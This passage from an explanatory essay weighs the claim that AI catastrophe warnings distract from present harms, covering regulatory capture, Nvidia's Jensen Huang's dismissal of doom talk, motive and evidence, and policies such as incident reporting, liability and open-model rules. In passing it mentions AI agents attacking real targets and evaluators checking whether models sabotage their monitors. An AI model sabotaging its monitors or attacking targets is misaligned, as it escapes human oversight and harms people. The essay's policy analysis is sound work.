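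Whether rules favour incumbents depends on how legislators write them. Suppose a compulsory test costs $5 million per model. That is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $5 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $10 million. A flat requirement would therefore protect the large company. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws avoid much of this problem. A ban on publishing model weights would do more to help companies that sell access to closed models, because it would remove some of their cheapest competitors.

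The charge that AI companies warn of future catastrophe to avoid regulation also has a weakness. Swoboda and colleagues think this would be a risky strategy, since frightened voters and politicians may demand stricter rules now. Several American states have passed laws about catastrophic risk since 2023, which partly supports their view, though companies may still prefer those laws to others they might have faced. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* also points out that the companies asking governments to take more responsibility are often the same ones arguing for a huge expansion in construction.

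Other companies have a commercial interest in dismissing the warnings. Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world in September 2026, makes most of its money from AI chips, so a slowdown in AI development would hurt its sales. That month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 and that people making such claims "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that Huang called the fears a "distraction", the word the critics use, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the UN.

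Huang accepted that safety concerns were legitimate but regarded safety mainly as an engineering problem. He also claimed that the companies warning of doom wanted relief from the laws that already apply to them. Hong quotes him urging people not to let the "doomsday narrative" achieve that. Huang sells chips to the AI industry, but his argument is nearly the same as that of Osborne, who wants the industry to pay for the damage it does.

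Other industry figures share Huang's position. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told people to concentrate on current problems instead of futuristic predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay on finite attention, is a vice president at Google. People with a stake in AI's success disagree about the warnings, so commercial interest cannot explain them in any simple way.

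### Motive and truth

Even a proven motive would not show whether a warning is true. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) criticises *Nature* for questioning scientists' motives without assembling comparable expertise to answer their claims. Price recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers who wanted the launch to go ahead overruled engineers' warnings that cold weather could damage its seals. The managers would have done better to examine the engineers' evidence than to resent their advice.

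The paper's title refers to Price's rule that the larger a possible disaster, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. The rule supports investigating the risk, but it doesn't determine how much money or attention the risk should get compared with fraud or discrimination. Price recognises that resources are limited and recommends that the same community work on both short-term and long-term risks.

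Motive does affect how much weight an unsupported opinion deserves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI poses a catastrophic danger, and an executive then issues a warning. If the executive was equally likely to issue it whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. If the executive had a 90 per cent chance of issuing it when the danger was real and a 60 per cent chance when it was not, the estimate should rise to about 7 per cent. The same reasoning applies to Huang's reassurance, so anyone who discounts the warning because the executive has something to sell should discount the reassurance too.

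The more important evidence, such as the UK AI Security Institute's record of AI agents attacking real targets, does not depend on whether chief executives' warnings are sincere. However, it supports only the early steps towards a catastrophe.

Some critics treat AI companies' behaviour as evidence of what their leaders really believe. Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if industry leaders thought their systems might soon kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Huang made a similar argument three years later, when he told an interviewer that if laboratories insist they cannot control their products, "we have to shut the labs down", as Ruberry reports. But the companies' behaviour is poor evidence in either direction. An executive who expects competitors to continue may believe that stopping alone would achieve little, as in the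 example of two states that each skip testing. That reasoning also suits someone who wants to keep building.

### Measures that serve both concerns and measures that do not

Much of the apparent conflict disappears in discussions of specific policies. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction a priority, agree that some research serves both purposes, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended. They also think nearly everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

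Incident reporting can also address both present and future harms if governments define an incident broadly. A system that collected reports of fraud, wrongful refusals and break-ins would help today's victims and might reveal early signs of something worse. One that used California's threshold for catastrophic risk would record very little about present harms.

Giving independent evaluators access to AI companies could also serve both concerns, though the access they need would differ. An evaluator checking whether a model sabotages its monitors needs the model and records of its behaviour, while one investigating discrimination needs to know who used a product and what happened to the people it was used to judge. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with evaluators in autumn 2026 were mostly about the first kind of question. Adding the second would in principle require little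 new, since the companies have already taken the difficult step of admitting outsiders.

Product liability, Osborne's preferred remedy, works much better for present harms than for catastrophes. A company that has to compensate people for wrongful decisions has a reason to prevent them. But at $10 million a life, a catastrophe that killed ten million people would create claims of $100 trillion, far more than any company could pay. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt the company, a larger disaster costs it nothing more, so liability alone gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

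The two concerns compete most directly for staff and money. Take again a testing programme with a budget of $100 million, and suppose it uses people and funds that would otherwise have prevented $500 million of fraud, so that its real cost is $500 million. If there is a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people and the tests remove a tenth of that risk, the programme is worth $1 billion and still justifies its cost. If the tests remove only a hundredth, it is worth $100 million, and society would have done better to keep fighting fraud. The distraction argument is therefore strongest against safety tests that do not work well. Governments could weaken it by charging frontier developers for the tests instead of taking money from consumer protection.

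The two concerns are harder to reconcile in rules about open models. Restricting the release of powerful models makes sense to someone who fears that a dangerous one could spread and be impossible to recall. Richards and colleagues point out that the same restriction can hinder efforts to make AI transparent and to prevent monopolies. A researcher studying bias can examine an open model without asking its maker for permission, and a small company can build on it without paying a larger rival. Restricting only models above a capability threshold would preserve these benefits for most models, but governments would still have to decide which concern comes first for the rest.
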